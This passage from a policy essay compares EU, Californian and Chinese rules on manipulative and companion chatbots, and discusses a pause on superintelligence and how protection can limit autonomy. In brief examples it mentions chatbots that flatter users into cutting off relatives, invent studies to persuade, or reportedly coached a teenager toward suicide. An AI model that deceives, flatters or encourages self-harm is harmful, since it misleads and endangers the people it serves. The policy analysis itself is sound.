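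California lets families opt out of school laptops, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). This respects parents' views, but a pupil without a school laptop can still get an essay from a chatbot on a phone.

A hospital could have doctors work without AI from time to time. If AI helps them find adenomas in 6 percentage points more of their patients, a hospital that turned it off for one examination in ten would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 1,000. Doctors could avoid most of that harm by practising on recorded examinations instead. Radiologists could judge a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, which would take longer but not make them less accurate. The disputed Polish study is weak evidence that doctors need this practice, and it doesn't show how much they would need.

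In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it feared that automation was eroding their skills. But the research on pilots found that thinking skills faded more than manual ones, so hand-flying alone would not train the skills that fade most. By analogy, lawyers and engineers would need to practice diagnosing problems and deciding what to do, as well as drafting the final document.

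### What the European Union and California prohibit

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulative AI. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
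- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that invents a study to persuade a man to stop smoking would probably not be banned, because quitting is good for him. One that flatters a man into cutting off his brother might meet the last two conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether flattery that nobody designed is "purposefully manipulative". The ban does not cover loss of skill, because a person who slowly gets worse at thinking has not been tricked into any particular decision.

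A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The penalties are severe, but they apply to a narrow set of cases, and a violation would be hard to prove because a court would need evidence of what the person would otherwise have done.

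The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates one type of product, the "companion chatbot", which it defines as a system able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If users could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person, the company must tell them that it is AI. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and, every three hours, remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

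In September 2026, California replaced the rules for minors with a stricter law, Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot had "coached" him, according to the Associated Press. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), by default limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's chatbots, and turns off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, simulating romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

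This is one of the few laws that deal directly with sycophancy. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin only on 1 July. The text appears to repeal the old break reminders in January, which would leave children without the old or the new version for six months.

The time limits would also do little about deskilling. The Chinese students who used AI spent about 45 minutes on a homework assignment, so they could have copied every answer within a one-hour session. Time limits make more sense against long emotional conversations, which the law is mainly about.

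Whether the law covers an ordinary chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how its company advertises it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because a system that remembers users and can meet their social needs may count as a companion. According to a California Assembly analysis of a parallel bill, an industry group said the costs would fall too heavily on startups, while a children's advocacy group said the bill was too weak.

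### China's rules and their first months

China has gone further with adults. Five government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties. Companies may not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent and so damage their real relationships, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and tell users who seem dependent that they are talking to a machine. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind.

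The rules exclude question-answering, work assistants and educational services that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they don't cover most of the uses that might lead people to lose skills or accept wrong answers. They were a response to a different worry, that people may choose AI over human company. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

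The same rules forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or incites people to undermine the state. A government that can stop companies from steering people's beliefs can also use that power to steer those beliefs itself. This risk exists everywhere but is greatest where courts and newspapers can't challenge the government. It is a reason to prefer rules about methods, such as deception, to rules about which opinions a chatbot may express.

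China also has the clearest record of enforcement so far. *Changes in Human-like Interaction Services* (Feng, 2026) describes how a district regulator in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn in May, before the new rules applied, after journalists found that users could skip its youth mode with one tap. Shanghai's regulator has removed 14,000 custom chatbots for violations. On 20 July, the national regulator announced a campaign against AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content.

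Some companies strengthened their checks. A reporter for the overseas edition of People's Daily found apps that required adults to enter their name and identity number, and some that locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But after the rules took effect, Feng's newspaper found an app offering sexualised characters, including one aged 16. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company would hardly notice. An order to stop providing the service is a more serious threat.

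The largest effect came from companies withdrawing services before anyone ordered them to. Three of China's most popular AI apps, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, shut down the feature that let people create or talk to custom characters. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan told Feng that the platforms had too many user-made characters to check, so closing the feature was the safe choice. She also thinks the rules don't make clear when a chatbot has induced addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in. Because the rule against dependence was vague, companies removed many characters that may have harmed nobody.

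### Slowing the development of stronger AI

Other proposals would stop or slow work on more capable AI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

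Some heads of AI companies would also like to go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get AI right but would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer a longer timeline, but that competition with foreign rivals made it hard to achieve. Neither offered to slow down alone, so the fact that both have kept building is consistent with what they said.

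President Donald Trump has taken the opposite position. In July 2025 he declared that America would win the AI race, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The order also asked for a national law that would override many state rules, but not those on child safety. Laws like California's are therefore much safer from federal interference than a limit on development would be.

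On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). An international agreement could address the companies' complaint about rivals, but only if countries could verify each other's compliance. Guterres can't compel the United States or China to join.

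A pause on stronger models would address the first premise of the argument and the risk of a takeover. It could also strengthen the case against the fifth premise, because institutions would have more time to adapt before AI could replace most of their staff. The main drawback is that a pause would delay whatever medical and scientific advances the stronger models would have produced.

However, a pause would not reduce dependence on existing models. The Turkish students learned less with a chatbot from 2023. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, pupils would still have that chatbot's much better successors, and the benefits office could still cut its staff. Companies that could no longer compete by making their models more intelligent might even try harder to make their products hard to stop using.

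Chatbot laws, conversely, can leave superintelligence uncovered. Adam's Law applies to companies that make a companion chatbot available to users in California, and Latham & Watkins thinks China's rules probably don't cover services for internal use or research. A laboratory could build a superintelligence and use it only to design weapons or further AI systems, without ever having to meet requirements such as reminding users to take a break. Someone who fears both dependence and superintelligence therefore needs both kinds of measure, and passing one doesn't make the other less urgent.

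### When protection limits autonomy

Measures that protect people from their own choices can limit the autonomy those measures are meant to preserve. The closure of custom characters in China shows how this can affect an adult. China Newsweek's *"Borderline" Content Ends Overnight* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend died in a car accident in June. She copied his voice with AI and gave a Doubao character his personality and their memories, hoping it would help her recover. Four days after she finished, she learned that the service was closing and felt she had lost him again.

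She knew the character wasn't him and had chosen it for a reason. Perhaps it would have kept her from accepting his death, but nobody had assessed whether it was harming her. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also find ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. Without that support, a ban takes away a source of comfort while people remain lonely.

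John Stuart Mill gave a useful test in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, a warning is enough, and the man may then decide whether to take the risk. Students who don't realise that copying answers stops them from learning are like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Someone who knows the risk and would still rather have AI write his letters may decide for himself.

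Informing people is the easiest measure to defend. The feedback messages in Maier's experiment left every answer available and told people something about themselves that they might not have noticed. Such messages can still become intrusive, since a company has to analyse how people think to comment on it. A warning also doesn't help much when a person already knows the danger but keeps giving in when a deadline is close.

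Defaults help with that problem. A chatbot that by default explains before it answers, or keeps notifications off, changes what people do without removing any option. One objection is that defaults work because people don't bother to change them, which comes close to bypassing their reasoning. But every product has some default, and it is hard to call one manipulation if the company announces it openly and lets users change it in a moment. Letting users set binding limits on themselves would be better still. A student could exercise her autonomy by blocking full answers until after her exams.

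Bans on what adults may use need much stronger reasons. They are easiest to justify against deception, because a person who has been lied to hasn't made an informed choice, and hardest to justify against a service that adults understand and want. Xin (2026), in *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, finds that the American and Chinese approaches to AI companions differ over when to override adults' choices. American laws have mostly let adults choose, intervening in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and aimed to protect them more actively. The American approach gives too little weight to how companies shape what users want, and the Chinese one leaves little room for adults who disagree about what is good for them.

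Rules for children are a different case, because children are still developing the judgement that autonomy requires. A limit that makes a 10-year-old practise writing gives him more choices at 20. This reasoning weakens as he grows up, yet Adam's Law applies the same default time limits to a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. Parents can relax the limits, but only if they are willing to set up an account.

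Protecting children also affects adults, because Adam's Law requires a company either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong expect the accepted methods for people who use a chatbot through a web browser to include face scans, government identification, and techniques that confirm a person's age without revealing anything else. If a company chooses to protect everyone, it can't lift the default limits until it actually knows that a user is an adult, so a 40-year-old who won't prove his age could be cut off after two hours.
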